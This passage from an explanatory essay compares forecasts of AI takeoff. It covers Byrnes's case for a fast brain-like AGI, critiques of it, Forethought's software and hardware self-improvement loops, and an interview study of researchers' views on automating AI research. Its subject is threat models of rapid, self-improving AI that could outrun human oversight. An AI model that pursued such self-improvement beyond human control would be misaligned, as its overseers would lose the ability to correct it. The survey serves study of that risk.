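Byrnes expects the fastest takeoff of these writers apart from Yudkowsky, but he thinks it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he contrasts three views of how an AI will learn a new kind of job, such as industrial design. People who see AI as a normal technology expect human engineers to adapt it to the job. Most people who expect AGI from language models think other AI systems will adapt it. Byrnes thinks a real AGI will work out the job by itself, as a person does.

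His evidence is the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He believes that it is more or less one learning algorithm applied everywhere. Even if he is wrong about that, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Evolution had little time to change that design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Deaf children in Nicaragua even created a grammatical language without being given one, while a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

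Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but none has led to a simulation that can do what the cortex does. He therefore thinks the most important idea is still missing, and that finding it will lead to a new paradigm.

Byrnes expects the new paradigm to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AGI at human speed and also train it from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. By his figure for GPT-4, that means under 2 × 10^22 calculations. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 calculations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 in its first twenty years, roughly thirty times Byrnes's limit. Even that is only about 3% of the compute used to train GPT-4, so his broader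 point that AGI would need little compute holds even if he is too optimistic about the graphics card. Both figures assume an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain.

He also expects that getting from the new approach's first impressive results to superintelligence will take little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions he finds in AI 2027. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates people, but it then has difficulty going much beyond them. A brain-like system can't gain ability by imitating people. It has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so by the time it can do valuable intellectual work, it already has most of what it needs to surpass people. Its makers could then add more artificial neurons, run it faster or connect many copies.

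He therefore estimates that takeoff would take between zero and two years, counted from when the approach still seems irrelevant to AGI. With enough parallel computing, training from scratch might take only a couple of weeks, and a single run might reach both the first impressive result and superintelligence. The world outside the laboratory would look much as it did before. In 2025 he thought the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he stressed that nobody knows.

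Self-improvement could shorten this takeoff, but not by much. Suppose 15 people would need two years to do the 30 person-years of research. If their AI took over after 18 months and worked ten times as fast, it would finish the last six months of work in about 18 days. The takeoff would shrink from 24 months to under 19. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks an AI good enough to transform AI research would already be good at almost everything else, so the decisive change would have happened before self-improvement began.

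If he is right, superintelligence would not arrive through an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because people would make the breakthrough and the first machine to result from it might already be superintelligent. An explosion could still follow. Neither the absence of feedback in today's AI research nor a low value of r for language models would be a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### Would somebody have found it already?

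Christiano's reasoning about profitable discoveries challenges Byrnes, because it implies that if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would probably have found at least part of it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs rarely unlock very profitable technologies that people could have had many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose barrel is thickest where the batter usually hits the ball.

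The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison than suitcases, which few people were trying hard to improve. Mathematicians have tried for generations to prove this conjecture about prime numbers, which carries a million-dollar prize. They have not published an accepted proof, but the proof might turn out to be short. His strongest reply is that the cortex already does things no known algorithm can, so at least one important idea must remain undiscovered.

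This answers the claim that no such algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that the final stage of progress would be quick. Christiano's supporters can accept a hidden breakthrough and still expect weak, expensive versions of it to come first. Extra speed, scale and copying could make up for their faults, so developers would use these advantages before the AI reached human level. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one that would allow impressive results but prevent superintelligence.

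A long comment on his post proposes one, the time needed to make the algorithm efficient. The first useful version might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain. More than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a huge cluster of chips would probably have trained a system that could automate much of AI research. Developers could also make the new approach useful sooner by combining it with language models or having it imitate people. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years to build.

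The same comment questions the analogy with AlphaZero. The commenter estimates that in Go, a tenfold increase in compute raised the system's strength by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player to well beyond the world champion is a rise of about 5.5 standard deviations, which would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, the commenter expects a tenfold increase to add only 1.2 standard deviations near the level of top humans, so the same rise would take almost 40,000 times as much compute.

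Byrnes's best defence is that his system would need so little compute that even a 40,000-fold increase might be feasible. That would raise the total from 2 × 10^22 calculations to 8 × 10^26, about forty times the compute used to train GPT-4. A leading company could probably manage that, but a small team with a few chips could not. The commenter therefore has the better case against a takeoff in a basement, but a much weaker one against a takeoff of two years or less inside a large company, where the data centres built for language models would already exist.

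### Three loops with different delays

In a later analysis at Forethought, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide self-improvement into three loops. The software loop is the one that could set off an explosion on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

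The software loop has the shortest delay, at about three months. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but it needs many months to produce enough of the new chips to matter. For example, if the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, producing as many chips as already exist takes about a year. New chip factories take years to build.

Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the same order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies own all the data about how their staff do it. By contrast, much knowledge about chips passes from expert to apprentice at other companies, and hardware experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots. The table gives Forethought's estimates for each stage, where "acceleration" means that each equal step in capability comes sooner than the last.

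| Loops in operation | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute that the newest loop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 10^13-fold |
| Software and chip technology | 75% | 10^6-fold |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | 90% | 10^5-fold, and another 10^9-fold with all the sun's energy |

These chances assume that regulation and war don't interfere. The 50% for software is based on the same kind of uncertain evidence as the estimates of r. The case for hardware is stronger. Historically, each doubling of hardware research effort produced roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar could buy. The argument for production is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and a little technical progress then makes growth accelerate. Shortages of raw materials could interfere, though people have generally found ways around them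 in the past.

A jump between GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, took roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. By that measure, software has room for about four more jumps, chip technology for two, and chip production for between two and five. An explosion that needed all three loops would therefore be slower to start but could go further. For example, if production doubled the number of chips every year, the first hundred-thousandfold increase would take about 17 years.

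Only the software loop is specific to one way of building AI. A better training method for transformers may be useless for a brain-like system, while a cheaper or faster chip can often run both. The loops for chip technology and production could therefore start under deep learning and later supply chips to whatever approach replaced it. They require an AI that can design chips, run factories and control robots well, but not one that can invent new learning algorithms. If deep learning stalled before it could do those things, people would have to keep doing them.

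The hardware loops wouldn't help every successor to deep learning equally, because a new algorithm might run badly on today's kind of chip or gain little from more chips. They would matter least at the start of Byrnes's takeoff, which needs very few chips, though a superintelligence could use as many as anyone made. They would matter most if AI software stopped improving but AI systems could already build computers without people.

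### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

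Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) overstated this result, reporting that all but two thought automated research could lead to an explosion. In 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

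The researchers mostly agreed that AI would first become a better programmer, then a research assistant, and eventually an independent researcher. Their predictions diverged after that. Those at the leading companies tended to see a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Eleven of the 25 mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder.

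One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, because even experts often can't recognise such ideas in advance. A researcher at a leading company objected to the idea that self-improvement would start suddenly, and saw it as gradual and already under way, which is close to Christiano's view.

Field and colleagues found that the two groups also work in very different cultures. Company researchers regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement, and have seen earlier objections fail. But committed believers are more likely to join these companies, which also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Academics see more reward for criticism, and some worry that colleagues will think they are cranks if they raise the subject. Either group could be biased, so the split is weak evidence about who is right.

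Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. If companies did this, the argument from slow adoption would be weaker, because the models could speed up AI research even if the public wasn't using them.

The sample was small and not random. The interviewers invited 182 people and recruited some through personal contacts. They had Claude sort many of the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the advances of 2026. One company researcher thought the length of tasks AI could complete would have to double about five more times to reach 40 hours. By METR's measurements, it had doubled more than three times by May 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

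### The positions compared

The table compares the main positions by the kind of AI they assume, the role of self-improvement and the speed they predict. Only three make self-improvement as central as Good did.

| Position | Assumed kind of AI | Role of self-improvement | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | A program that can rewrite itself | Central, within one project | Days, weeks or perhaps months |
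| Hanson | Brain emulations, though his argument about innovation is more general | Spread across the whole economy | No sudden lead for one project, but the economy might come to double every month or so |
| Christiano | Any kind that many groups are developing | Grows gradually as AI does more research | Several years of obvious change before superintelligence |
| Davidson's compute model | Deep learning that improves with effective compute | Grows as AI automates more tasks | Even odds of under 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive work |
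| AI 2027 | Agents based on language models | Central, mostly through software | Four months in the scenario, from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Any kind, with today's AI as the main case | Small, because slow processes outside the laboratory limit it | Decades |
| Byrnes | An undiscovered, brain-like algorithm | Optional | 0 to 2 years after the approach still seemed irrelevant |
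| Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill | Any kind for the hardware loops, mainly today's AI for software | Central, through up to three loops | Delays of about 3 months per cycle for software and years for new factories |
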